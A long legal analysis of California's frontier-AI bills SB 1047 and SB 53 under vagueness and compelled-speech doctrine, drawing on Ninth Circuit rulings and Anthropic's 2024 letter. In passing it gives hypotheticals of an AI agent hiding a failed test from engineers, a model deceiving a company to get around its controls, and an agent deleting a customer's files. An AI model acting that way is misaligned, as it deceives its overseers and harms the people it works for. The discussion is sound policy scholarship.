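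Businesses brought many such cases at the time. According to *A Political Interpretation of Vagueness Doctrine* (2019), litigants first used the doctrine in the early twentieth century to attack economic regulation. *Nash* and *Cohen Grocery* suggest that the word "reasonable" matters less than what it describes. Judges had long experience with restraints of trade, but a grocer had no way to work out a reasonable price for sugar under the price law. In 1963 the Court upheld a ban on "unreasonably low prices" in a case against a dairy accused of selling below cost to destroy its competitors. The dairy's costs provided a baseline for judging its prices, and the law required bad intent.

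### Why business rules can be less precise

The modern test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside, Hoffman Estates* (1982). An Illinois village required shops to get a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". A shop called Flipside, which sold records, pipes and "roach clips", sued before the village had enforced the ordinance against it. The Court upheld the ordinance and explained that the clarity the Constitution demands depends on the kind of law:

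- Rules for businesses can be less precise, because they often cover a narrow subject and because courts expect a business to read the law before acting. The business may also be able to ask an agency what the law means.
- Civil laws can be less precise than criminal ones, because the consequences of a wrong guess are less severe.
- A requirement that the violator knew or intended something makes a law less likely to trap innocent people.
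- A law that threatens free speech or another constitutional right must be clearer. The Court called this perhaps the most important factor.

The Court also distinguished an imprecise but understandable standard from no standard at all. Where no constitutional right was at stake, a business could have a whole law struck down for vagueness only by showing that the law was vague in every application. Flipside couldn't do that because the ordinance plainly covered its roach clips.

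Later cases complicate this test. In *Chicago v. Morales* (1999), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a criminal ban on gang members loitering "with no apparent purpose", and contrasted it with business rules that require intent. *FCC v. Fox* (2012) involved only civil sanctions, but the Court still set aside indecency findings against broadcasters because the regulator had not warned them that a fleeting expletive or a moment of nudity would count. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Court rejected the idea that a vague law survives merely because it clearly covers some conduct. Justice Gorsuch, writing separately in *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), questioned why civil laws should get easier treatment when their penalties can be harsher than criminal ones. Rice's *Reforming Variable Vagueness* similarly describes the *Hoffman Estates* categories as blunt.

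On most of these factors, the AI bills became safer over time, but SB 53 did worse on official guidance.

| Factor | SB 1047, February 2024 | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal penalty | Perjury | None | None |
| Highest civil penalty | 30 percent of development costs, excluding labor | 30 percent of the cost of the training computation | $1 million per violation |
| Required statements | Sworn certificate | Published protocol and signed statement of compliance | Published framework and reports |
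| State body that could clarify the safety terms | Frontier Model Division | Government Operations Agency | None |

### Two California laws in court

NetChoice, a trade association of online businesses, challenged California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, a 2022 law on children's online privacy, before it took effect. In March 2026 a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, concluded in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* that several of the law's clauses were probably too vague to enforce (Judge Smith, 2026). One clause barred a business from using a child's data in a way it knew, or had reason to know, was "materially detrimental" to a child's health or well-being. Others allowed certain uses only if the business had a compelling reason to think they were in "the best interests of children".

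The act failed even though it carried only civil penalties, of up to $7,500 per child, so a business regulation can fail even under the more lenient test. The state offered clear examples of detriment, such as using a child's data to connect the child with an abuser or to recommend gambling. Smith replied that the act gave no guidance on harder cases, such as lost sleep, distraction or hurt feelings. The ban also covered harm to any single child, so a service with millions of users could be liable for one child's reaction. The words "reason to know" didn't fix the vagueness, because a business can't know that a harm is material if nobody can tell what "material" covers.

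The state had also argued that family courts routinely use the "best interests" standard. Smith accepted that the standard is clear enough there, where a judge studies one child and a detailed record, but a website would have to apply it in advance to every child who might visit. Marmor (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Issues Mixed Ruling on California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act*, notes that other states' design codes use the same terms, so the ruling could lead to challenges elsewhere.

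The other law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the law doesn't specify how detailed the summary must be, and that the Attorney General had issued no guidance when the institute wrote. Elon Musk's company xAI asked a federal court to block the law, arguing that its provisions violated the Due Process Clause on their face. The company also made free speech and trade secret claims.

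Judge Jesus Bernal refused in March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. He also wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), but a preliminary injunction requires a likelihood. AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta* describes the decision as the first federal ruling to uphold a state AI transparency law. That goes a little too far because, as Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* explains, the judge did not decide that the law was constitutional. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026 and had not ruled by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

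### "Reasonably exclude" under oath

The February 2024 version of SB 1047 was the most exposed to a vagueness challenge, because a developer had to swear that it could "reasonably exclude" a hazardous capability. CalChamber complained of "vague and impractical" requirements backed by potential criminal liability. The developer also had to decide what "may come close" to a hazardous capability and how large a "reasonable margin for safety" should be, so one imprecise term depended on others. Even whether the bill applied might have been unclear, because it covered models that fell below the threshold on a specific benchmark but were "of otherwise similar general capability".

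Supporters could reply that perjury requires a knowing falsehood, and courts count such a requirement in a law's favor. Smith's reasoning about "reason to know" limits this reply, because an officer can't knowingly lie about meeting a standard if nobody can tell what it requires. An officer who swore that a lab had run forty tests when it had run ten would know the statement was false. It would be much harder to tell what would make the oath false if the officer swore that the model did not "come close" to a hazardous capability.

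A court would probably have upheld the perjury clause for lies about the tests, but it might have refused to apply the clause to a dispute over the size of the safety margin.

CalChamber had a stronger case against the duty to report safety incidents, which included a model "autonomously engaging in a sustained sequence of unsafe behavior". The bill did not define "unsafe", so a developer could reasonably wonder whether the word covered an AI agent that kept deleting a customer's files, or only one that endangered lives. The final text removed the word and covered only incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

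### "Reasonable assurance"

Critics objected that the bill did not define "reasonable assurance" beyond saying that it did not mean full or practical certainty. But the phrase has worked in other laws. Since 1977 federal law has required public companies to keep accounting controls that give "reasonable assurances" that, for example, managers authorized a transaction. Congress later defined this as the degree of assurance that would satisfy prudent officials in running their own affairs. Federal regulators also license a nuclear reactor only if they find reasonable assurance that it can run without endangering the public.

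The design code case offers some further support. One clause of that law requires businesses to estimate children's ages with a "reasonable level of certainty appropriate to the risks" of their data practices. The trial judge found that NetChoice was unlikely to win its vagueness claim against this clause, and the outcome of the appeal did not depend on that finding. "Reasonable assurance" is about as precise, so it would probably have survived a vagueness challenge too.

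The nuclear comparison is imperfect, however, because a regulator must decide whether a reactor's assurance is good enough before the owner starts it, whereas a developer under SB 1047 might have learned that its assurance was inadequate only when the Attorney General sued. Guidance from the Frontier Model Division could have partly addressed this problem. The Supreme Court said in *Hoffman Estates* that administrative rules will often make an uncertain economic standard clear enough.

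### "Unreasonable risk"

SB 1047 banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but it did not specify how probable the harm had to be or how many deaths counted as "mass casualties". A challenger could have compared this standard with the ban on "unreasonable" prices in *Cohen Grocery*.

*Johnson* provides a good reply to the vagueness objection. The Supreme Court struck down a sentencing clause about crimes that posed a "serious potential risk" of injury, because judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and guess how risky it was. The majority distinguished this clause from the many criminal laws that apply terms such as "unreasonable risk" to what a defendant did on a particular occasion. Under SB 1047, a court would likewise have judged the release of one model, with its own test results and safeguards.

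This reply answers only part of the objection. In *United States v. Williams* (2008), the Court explained that a law is vague if people can't tell which fact matters, not just because that fact is hard to prove. If two experts disagree about whether a model has a one in 1,000 or one in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, that is a problem of proof. But they might agree on one in 10,000 and still disagree about whether that risk is unreasonable. SB 1047 left the question of reasonableness to the court, as negligence law does, but there were no past AI catastrophes to guide the answer.

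The August amendments reduced the danger of arbitrary enforcement. The final text of SB 1047 reserved the large fines for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat, so a disagreement about a model's long-term risk could not by itself have led to a large fine.

### "Reasonable care"

"Reasonable care" was the least vulnerable of the four phrases to a vagueness challenge. Opponents could still cite the design code ruling, which shows that a standard can be clear in one field and vague in another. They could also use Gorsuch's argument about harsh civil penalties, since a first violation involving a model that cost $500 million in computation could have led to a $50 million fine.

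Reasonable care is easier to carry over to AI than "best interests" was to websites. It has always required people to make decisions in advance that affect strangers. A company that designs car brakes must think about all the drivers who will use them, not just one whose habits it knows. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* argues that the bill was clearer than existing tort law. That seems right, since the bill listed factors for courts to consider. If a court found "reasonable care" unconstitutionally vague, it would cast doubt on a large part of American law.

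The final text was therefore unlikely to fail as a whole on vagueness grounds. Its weakest point was that it did not define how much risk was unreasonable, but even there a challenger would have struggled to show that the ban had no understandable core. For example, a developer that knew its model reliably guided novices through building a biological weapon, and released it with no safeguards, could hardly have claimed that it lacked fair notice.

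### Terms that SB 53 still leaves open

SB 53 reduces the problem of notice because the company writes many of its own rules and can rewrite any that are unclear. The penalties are also civil and fairly small. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection records that late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

The company doesn't write the whole law, though. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) gives exact numbers for the deaths, injuries and property damage that make a risk catastrophic, but the risk must also be "foreseeable and material", and the bill sets no probability for "material". If a company's experts estimate a one in 5,000 chance that a model will help somebody kill more than 50 people, one reader might call the risk material because of the deaths, and another might call it remote. The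 company would take a legal risk by announcing that the model "poses no catastrophic risk", but it could avoid most of that risk by publishing the estimate instead.

A challenger would cite the design code case, where "materially detrimental" failed, but the comparison is only partly fair. That law never made clear which harms to a child's well-being counted, while SB 53 names the harms and lists three kinds of model behavior that can cause them. The ban on "materially false or misleading" statements uses "materially" in a familiar way. In securities law, for example, a false statement is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider the truth important. But because the ban restricts speech, a court might demand more clarity than it would from an ordinary business rule.

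The exception for statements "reasonable under the circumstances" is less of a vagueness problem, because a company that makes accurate statements never needs it and courts apply much the same test in negligence cases.

The reporting rules are harder to apply. For example, when a model deceives a company to get around its controls, the company must report this only if the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". If an AI agent working on a lab's software hid a failed test from the engineers, the lab would have to decide whether this revealed a greater risk of mass deaths, and whether the increase was material. As in the first version of SB 1047, one imprecise term depends on another.

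SB 53 doesn't expressly give any state body the power to settle such questions by regulation. The definitions that the Department of Technology reviews each year don't include "catastrophic risk". SB 53 has a severability clause, so if a court struck down one phrase, the duty to publish and follow a framework could survive. The design code has no such clause, and the parties are still arguing about how much of it can stand once an invalid provision is removed.

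### When the framework is vague

Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 does not require a safety plan to be specific enough for an outsider to check. A company can therefore promise "robust testing proportionate to the risk", which is at least as vague as anything in SB 1047.

If the Attorney General sued over such a promise, the company could argue that it was too vague to support a penalty. This would be an unusual vagueness claim because the company wrote the promise itself, but due process still requires fair notice of what the state punishes. A judge might avoid the constitutional question by reading the promise narrowly, which would also spare the company the penalty.

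The vagueness doctrine protects whoever might be punished, so it does little for customers, researchers or neighbors who can't tell what a company has promised. Vague frameworks could lead to uneven enforcement, because the Attorney General can more easily sue a lab that made precise promises than one that made vague promises and did less testing. SB 1047's requirement for detail would have narrowed that difference while leaving each lab to choose its own tests.

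## Compelled speech: does describing one's own policy differ from certifying safety?

A law can give fair notice and still violate the First Amendment if the state lacks a good enough reason to compel speech. SB 53 looks safer on this point than the early versions of SB 1047. A company that describes its own safety policy seems only to report a fact, while an officer who certifies that a model lacks hazardous capabilities must reach a conclusion. Whether that difference helps the state in court depends on which of three tests the judges apply.

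### The three tests

| Test | Speech it covers | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Speech whose content the state dictates, unless it counts as commercial | The rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |
| *Central Hudson*, or intermediate scrutiny | Commercial speech | The interest is substantial, and the rule directly advances it and is no more extensive than necessary |
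| *Zauderer* | Commercial speech that is purely factual and uncontroversial | The rule is reasonably related to a substantial interest and is neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome |

Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) write in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that laws rarely survive strict scrutiny, while most disclosure laws survive *Zauderer*. The two tests that are easier for laws to pass, *Central Hudson* and *Zauderer*, are named after Supreme Court cases. *Central Hudson* (1980) concerned a New York ban on promotional advertising by electric utilities. *Zauderer* (1985) concerned an Ohio lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Court let Ohio require him to mention those costs.

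Before choosing a test, a court asks whether the law regulates speech at all. A ban on racial discrimination in hiring forces an employer to take down a sign reading "white applicants only", but the Supreme Court treats that as a side effect of a rule about conduct.

If the law does compel speech, the next question is whether the speech is commercial. Commercial speech includes, at its core, speech that proposes a sale, such as an advertisement, but courts disagree about how far the category extends beyond that. When a biscuit maker has to list grams of sugar on its label, the speech is commercial and factual, so *Zauderer* probably applies. If the state made the company print "this product is helping to ruin the nation's health" on the packet, a court would probably apply at least *Central Hudson*. If the state made the company publish its opinion of sugar taxes, a court would probably apply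 strict scrutiny.

The requirement that a compelled disclosure be "uncontroversial" has become harder to satisfy since 2018, when the Supreme Court struck down a California law on notices in crisis pregnancy centers, partly because abortion is controversial. Scientific disagreement about a danger can also make a warning controversial. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe rulings against cancer warnings for acrylamide and glyphosate on this ground. But in 2019 the Ninth Circuit upheld a city's warning about radiation from mobile phones, despite disagreement over the risk.

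Judges also disagree about when *Zauderer* applies. The Supreme Court has applied it only to misleading advertising, and a minority of judges would limit it to that. Others apply it to many kinds of factual disclosures. Some avoid the question by first applying the stricter *Central Hudson* test and upholding the law if it passes.

### Two rulings from 2024

In August 2024, the Ninth Circuit blocked part of California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act on free speech grounds, about a year and a half before its vagueness ruling on the same law. The blocked part required businesses to write a report on the risks to children, with a plan for reducing those risks, before offering an online service that children were likely to use. The Attorney General could ask for the report, but the public could not see it.

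The Ninth Circuit held that the report requirement in California's Age-Appropriate Design Code "clearly compels speech" because businesses had to "opine on potential harm to children", as Byte Back (2024) reports. California argued that the reports were confidential and that the law regulated conduct, but the court rejected both arguments, according to Business2Community. *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Key Part of the CA Age-Appropriate Design Code* (Goldman, 2024) explains why the court applied strict scrutiny. Businesses had to give subjective opinions, "disconnected from any economic transaction", on harms that included other people's speech, and then protect children from that speech. The court also objected to what it saw as indirect censorship, with the state "delegating the controversial question" of what harms children to the companies, in a passage quoted by the American Enterprise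 Institute.

Judge Smith, who wrote the opinion, thought that a duty to measure and disclose some kinds of risk might be acceptable, but the duty in this case concerned the risk that children would see disfavored speech. This distinction also matters outside AI, since 18 of 20 state consumer privacy laws require risk assessments for some uses of personal data, according to the National Law Review.

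The same three judges heard a second case, *X Corp. v. Bonta*, on the same day and decided it in September. It concerned AB 587, which applied to social media companies with at least $100 million in annual revenue. The law required these companies to report to the Attorney General twice a year on whether their terms of service defined six categories of content, including hate speech, disinformation and harassment, and to provide any definitions (Smith, 2024). They also had to describe their existing policies on these categories and report how many posts they had flagged and removed. Penalties could reach $15,000 per violation per day.

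The trial judge applied *Zauderer* and refused to block AB 587, reasoning that companies only had to identify their existing policies, "if any", and did not have to adopt any of the state's categories. A defender of SB 53's frameworks would make much the same argument, but the Ninth Circuit rejected it and applied strict scrutiny. According to the passage quoted in *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* (Goldman, 2024), whether a company classes a particular post about election fraud as misinformation is a sensitive opinion, and writing that opinion into a policy does not by itself make it commercial speech. The court thought consumers would still have learned something useful if companies had disclosed which categories they moderated without having to define them.

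The opinion also contains a remark that helps California. According to Sokhansanj and Arnold, the court suggested that a law could require companies to disclose their terms of service and existing moderation policies. The court objected to AB 587 because it also made companies address "intensely debated and politically fraught topics".

The ruling did not settle whether every such law is valid. X had not appealed the duty to post its terms of service publicly, and in a footnote Smith left undecided the parts of the report that did not mention the six categories, such as how a company responds to user complaints. On the safest reading, a state may be able to make a company disclose a policy it already has, but runs into difficulty when it chooses contested questions and makes the company answer them.

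### Training data

AB 2013, which requires summaries of training data, is closer to SB 53 in subject. When Judge Bernal refused to block AB 2013 in March 2026, he started from strict scrutiny and moved to a more lenient test only because he found that the summaries were probably commercial speech. He reasoned that they gave the public information for comparing AI models on the market, and so related to an "actual or potential" transaction.

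xAI replied that the law's real aim was to root out certain kinds of bias in the data. It relied on a legislative analysis, but Bernal found that the passage came from a supporter's testimony, and that nothing in the statute required companies to discuss bias.

The judge was inclined to think the summaries factual and uncontroversial. But he applied *Central Hudson* rather than *Zauderer*, because the case had so little to do with misleading advertising, and decided it was too early to tell whether the law demanded more than necessary. California's law therefore stayed in force without a ruling that it was constitutional. Under *Central Hudson*, a state must justify how much information it demands, as well as show that the information is true and useful.

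On appeal, xAI is asking for strict scrutiny and argues that even a partial account of its sources could help rivals, according to Popular AI. California treats the summaries as factual product disclosures. At the hearing in November, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The same question would arise under SB 53, which requires companies to explain how they make decisions as well as what their products contain.

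### The climate ruling

On 9 November 2026 the Ninth Circuit decided *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a case about two California climate laws from 2023. Wiener wrote one of them, SB 253, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026). SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies with annual revenue above $1 billion. Senator Henry Stern's SB 261 covers about 2,675 companies with revenue above $500 million. The plaintiffs included the US Chamber of Commerce and the American Farm Bureau Federation, according to Stempel's *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* (2026).

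The laws required three kinds of disclosure. SB 253 covered a company's Scope 1 and 2 emissions, which come from its own operations and the energy it buys, and its Scope 3 emissions, which come from suppliers, customers and others outside its control. SB 261 required a report every two years on how climate change might harm the company financially and what the company was doing about it.

California argued that all of this was commercial speech, with investment as the relevant transaction. Its lawyers said that investors, lenders and insurers use such information to price risk, and that voluntary reports are selective and inconsistent, according to FBT Gibbons' *After Ninth Circuit's SB 261 Oral Argument*. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen, writing for the majority, accepted this argument for direct emissions. She wrote that such disclosures "function like product warnings in capital markets" (quoted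 in WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed*, 2026), because high emissions may signal lower returns. The companies reported facts about themselves and did not have to accept blame or endorse the state's climate policy.

The majority then applied intermediate scrutiny, without deciding whether *Zauderer* applied. It found two substantial interests, giving investors accurate data and reducing emissions, and credited studies in which mandatory reporting of direct emissions cut them by about 7 to 8 percent. But as Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains, the majority rejected the state's claim that the law prevented misleading advertising, because the record did not show that companies discussing climate change routinely misled people. It also refused to require the state to make its own estimates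 or limit the law to public companies.

The requirement to report indirect emissions failed because it concerned what other people did. The majority thought such reports too remote from a company's own operations and its dealings with investors to be commercial speech, so it applied strict scrutiny. A company would have to collect figures from its suppliers or use industry averages, and neither would be accurate enough to justify the requirement. The state also had no relevant evidence that such reports reduced emissions.

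The majority objected to the climate-risk reports for a different reason. According to Morrison Foerster, it objected that companies had to predict uncertain events, such as future legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations. They also had to judge how climate change should influence their business models. WilmerHale quotes the majority as calling the results "subjective ideological assessments". The majority again applied strict scrutiny, and the law failed because California could have encouraged voluntary disclosure or regulated emissions directly.

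Judge Mark Bennett, who had also sat on the two 2024 cases, dissented in part. The decision is preliminary and addresses only which side is likely to win. Even so, it is the clearest recent account of how the Ninth Circuit separates facts about a business from opinions about risk. In 2025, when the court first treated the two laws differently, FBT Gibbons' *Ninth Circuit's January 9, 2026 Hearing on SB 261* described a line between "compelled data and compelled narrative".

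### Four documents under the tests

SB 1047 and SB 53 called for both data and narrative, often in the same document. None of these rulings concerned either bill, so they can be applied to the bills only by analogy.

| Document | Best argument for the state | Best argument against it |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate that a model lacks hazardous capabilities, filed with an agency (early SB 1047) | The company chose to claim an exemption | The officer had to make a prediction in the state's terms |
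| Published safety and security protocol (final SB 1047) | It helped a court enforce a separate duty of care | A court could enforce that duty without publication |
| Published framework (SB 53) | The company chooses its own policy and words | The state chooses the ten subjects |
| Published summary of a catastrophic-risk assessment (SB 53) | It concerns the company's own product | It mixes test results with forecasts |

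A company certifying that it can "reasonably exclude" a hazardous capability is making a judgment about what skilled people might later do with a model. On content alone, the certificate resembles the climate-risk reports more than the emissions figures. Filing it privately would not have removed the compelled-speech problem, given the ruling on the children's reports.

But nobody had to claim the exemption, and the certificate determined which safety duties applied. A homeowner who wants a permit for an extension must also describe the plans truthfully, and few people would call that compelled speech. In mid-2024, Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* defended this part of the bill as a rule about what models do. The critics it answers mainly argued that model weights and outputs are protected speech, not that the certificate was compelled. A court would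 probably have upheld the certificate as part of a rule on conduct.

The yearly certificate for companies without the exemption was more exposed to a compelled-speech challenge, because it was compulsory and had to describe the hazardous capabilities the model had or might have. In 2015, a federal appeals court in Washington considered a similar demand in a case about minerals that fund armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The court let the government require companies to investigate their suppliers and file reports, but not to state that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". A lab could have argued that "hazardous capability" was also an unflattering government label. The state would have replied that a product's ability to help someone build a weapon can be tested, whereas the minerals label carried a moral accusation.

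The later statement of compliance did not use the label. It resembled the certificates about company accounts that American chief executives have had to sign since 2002, but it also required a forecast, because it had to include an assessment of the risk that the protocol would prove insufficient.

Most of the protocol would have been instructions to a lab's own staff, such as which tests to run and when to shut a model down. The state could have required the lab to follow good instructions without raising much of a First Amendment problem. The requirement to publish the protocol was harder to defend, but the state had a fair argument under *Central Hudson* because publication would have let outsiders check whether the lab had kept to its plan, and redactions would have protected the lab's secrets.

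**The assessment.** A single transparency report under SB 53 might contain these four sentences:

- "We released the model on 4 May."
- "It refused 93 of 100 requests for help with biological weapons."
- "An outside team tested it for ten working days."
- "We judge the remaining risk of mass casualties to be low."

The first three sentences are like figures for direct emissions, which a company could dislike publishing but could hardly dispute. The fourth is a forecast about rare events and unknown criminals, and experts who accept all the figures may still disagree with it.

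SB 53 does not explicitly require the company to write the fourth sentence. But if the framework calls for an overall judgment of risk, the company must include that judgment in its summary of results. A careful company could limit its legal risk by writing a framework that calls only for measurements and leaves the conclusions to the reader. But it would then publish less about whether it thought the model was safe, which would make the assessment less useful.

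The state could distinguish the climate-risk reports because they concerned risks to a company's finances. SB 53's assessments concern the harm a company's product might do to other people, which makes them closer to traditional product warnings. This distinction is good but doesn't fully answer the objection, since Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that judges may be warier of disclosures that make a product look harmful than of those that just explain how it works.

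### Is a framework only a report of the company's own policy?

The argument for upholding SB 53's framework requirement has a weakness at each step. It holds that a company is only reporting its own policy, and that the policy's existence is a fact, whatever anyone thinks of the policy. The report is commercial speech, on this argument, because the policy concerns a product the company sells. A court should therefore apply *Zauderer*, or at worst *Central Hudson*, and uphold the requirement.

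The claim that SB 53 only makes a developer describe its own policy is easiest to attack on the word "own." AB 587 required companies to say whether they defined certain categories, and a company could answer no. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to have protocols for catastrophic risk and to write about all ten subjects, even if it previously had no policy on some of them. In this respect, SB 53 requires more than AB 587, the law that failed.

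A state can also influence a company's policy by choosing which subjects it must cover. When AB 587 was still a bill, Goldman, as quoted by AEI, argued that naming certain content would signal to platforms that they should make special decisions about it to please regulators. SB 53 likewise selects risks for labs to address. A lab might think that escape from human control is science fiction and that fraud is the real danger, but its framework must still cover its use of models that could get around oversight.

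The state would answer that SB 53 leaves the lab free to write that it thinks the danger is remote. It could add that requiring a company to plan for a danger regulates conduct. Meat plants must write safety plans, for example, and it is hard to call that duty an attack on free speech. The answer works well for the duties to write, implement and comply with a framework, but less well for the duty to publish one, since meat plants do not have to post their plans online.

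It is also doubtful that a company describing its own policy states only facts. Suppose a framework contains the sentence "we treat a model as dangerous if it doubles a novice's chance of making a pathogen". It is a fact that the company has this threshold, but the sentence also expresses the view that a smaller increase is tolerable. Under the reasoning in *X Corp.*, a state cannot turn an opinion into a fact just by asking for the document that contains it. The whole document is also built around the state's definition of catastrophic risk.

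Still, a platform's definition of racism concerns what its users may say, while a weapons threshold governs when a company will restrict an AI model and rests on tests that other people could repeat. Smith's reservation about other kinds of risk fits the threshold quite well. But experts disagree about nearly everything to do with AI catastrophes, so the state's argument gets harder if a court treats scientific dispute as enough to make a statement controversial, as in the acrylamide and glyphosate cases.

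The remaining claim is about commerce. A company publishes a transparency report when it offers a model to outsiders, so the report is close to a sale, and business customers may compare reports before they buy. The framework is further from a sale because it covers security, governance and models that nobody outside the company will use, and the people most at risk from a catastrophe may never buy anything from the company. Customers never see the summaries about internal use that the company sends to the Office of Emergency Services.

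California could use *Sanchez* to get around this, since the majority accepted investors as the audience for direct-emissions figures. An investor in a lab would want to know if its model might cause a disaster and ruin the company. But California made the same argument about indirect emissions and lost because the connection was too remote. A lab could add that misuse of its model, like a supplier's emissions, is the conduct of others. The comparison is weak for a test that the lab runs on its own model, but stronger for an estimate of how many criminals would use the model and what they would achieve.

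If a court classed the framework as commercial speech, California would probably win. Preventing mass deaths is a substantial interest, and it doesn't have to be an interest of customers, since the court in *Sanchez* accepted reducing emissions as well as informing investors. It would be harder to show that the law directly advances that interest, because nobody can produce a figure like the 7 to 8 percent for disasters that have never happened. The state would do better to rely on evidence that frameworks give customers, investors and researchers accurate information they can use. The law's revenue threshold and allowance for redactions would help show that it doesn't require too much.

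California would probably lose under strict scrutiny. The state could say that preventing mass deaths is more urgent than informing investors about the climate, but it would also have to show that the law is narrowly tailored. A lab would argue that California could instead encourage voluntary frameworks, which several companies had published before the law, or test the models itself.

These difficulties would not invalidate every part of SB 53. Release dates, supported languages and intended uses are ordinary facts about a product, and reports that a model has injured somebody are also mainly factual. A court could uphold the requirements to disclose facts and block the requirements to disclose judgments, as the Ninth Circuit did with the climate laws. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislatures to reduce the risk by asking for facts instead of judgments, tying them to the product, and avoiding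 the state's own framing of contested issues. Under SB 53, the state would then ask which tests a company ran, who ran them and what the scores were, but it would no longer require the company to explain why the scores are good enough, which is the part many readers want most.

### Why a rule on conduct may be easier to defend

A law that restricts a business less can be more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. If California ordered labs to test their models for ten days and withhold any that gave real help with making a nerve agent, the order would not tell the labs what to say, and they could still criticize it publicly. A law that let labs release any model but required them to publish their opinion of the danger would raise a compelled-speech problem.

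In the climate ruling, the climate-risk reporting requirement failed partly because California could have regulated emissions instead, which would have burdened speech less, no matter how much more it cost the companies. By the same reasoning, SB 1047's ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk would be a "less restrictive" alternative to SB 53's published assessments, though few labs would call it less restrictive in the ordinary sense.

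Direct rules also raise speech problems, since a lab might argue that a ban on releasing a model restricts the publication of its weights. Lawfare considers this argument weak and compares such rules to a ban on fires in a dry year, which is constitutional even though it stops protesters from burning effigies. A release ban would also raise questions about vagueness that a published framework largely avoids. Neither objection concerns compelled speech, so a state that wanted only to escape the compelled-speech cases would have had good reason to keep the ban.

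The final SB 1047 also compelled speech. It required developers to publish and file documents, and its statement of compliance had to include a risk judgment that the Ninth Circuit might well have objected to. The two bills compel roughly the same amount of speech, but SB 53 depends on it much more.

The documents required by SB 1047 helped enforce its duty of care, much as a restaurant's temperature log helps a health inspector. That gave the state a reason to require each document besides informing the public. SB 53 has no safety standard for its documents to help enforce, so the state must rely more on the value of the information to justify requiring them.

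Suppose a court blocked every required publication and filing in both bills. Under SB 1047, labs would still have owed reasonable care and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Under SB 53, labs might still have to write and follow a framework without publishing it, and the whistleblower protections might also survive. The Attorney General would then have to enforce promises that nobody outside the company had read, and would probably rely on whistleblowers to reveal both the promise and the breach.

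## What drove the change of design

Dropping the oath and "reasonable assurance" made SB 1047 less open to a vagueness challenge, but SB 53 depends more on compelled speech than SB 1047 did. These legal effects don't show why anyone made the changes. The letters, statements and committee papers of the time are better evidence, and they concern two decisions by Wiener. In August 2024, he removed the oath from SB 1047 and replaced reasonable assurance with reasonable care. In July 2025, he expanded SB 53 into a disclosure law that did not hold companies to an outside safety standard.

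### The timing of the court rulings

The Ninth Circuit's two compelled-speech rulings of 2024 came too late to explain the August amendments. The bill's supporters announced the amendments on 15 August. The court ruled on the children's design code on 16 August and decided *X Corp. v. Bonta* on 4 September. The amended bill was printed on 19 August, after the design code ruling, but Calvin had listed both changes in an overview written before then.

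Wiener did have an earlier warning, because a federal trial judge had blocked the design code on free speech grounds in September 2023, five months before he introduced SB 1047. But that December another trial judge refused to block AB 587, the social media law, so the rulings were split in early 2024. By July 2025 the Ninth Circuit had ruled against California in both cases. Based on the dates alone, concerns about compelled speech could therefore have influenced the design of SB 53.

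### What Anthropic asked for

In a letter to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024) offered to support SB 1047 if the legislature made a long list of changes. Its main complaint was about "pre-harm enforcement", meaning the state's power to sue over an inadequate safety plan before anybody had been hurt. Anthropic thought this might suit an industry with known best practices, but that best practices in AI safety were still a research question. As an example, it said its leaders had spent months drafting its voluntary safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. Anthropic feared the state might "simply be wrong" about which precautions worked.

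Under Anthropic's alternative, each company would write and publish its own plan. Before a catastrophe, the state could act only if a company had no plan, failed to implement its plan, lied about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. After a catastrophe, a company would share liability if its plan had fallen short of best practices in a way that contributed to the harm. Anthropic also proposed removing the word "perjury", which it listed among its "minor changes" because the word wasn't essential to the bill's aims.

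| Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| The state does not set the content of the plan | No, the plan had to satisfy the duty of care | Yes, apart from the ten required subjects |
| Companies publish their plans | Yes | Yes |
| No Frontier Model Division | Yes, but another agency took over some of its powers | Yes |
| No mention of perjury | Yes | Yes |
| No fines for a weak plan before harm or imminent danger | Yes, but the Attorney General could seek court orders | Yes |
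| 15 days to report incidents | No, 72 hours | Yes, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| No whistleblower rules for contractors | No | Yes |
| Liability if a weak plan contributes to a catastrophe | Partly, since a court would consider the plan's quality | No |

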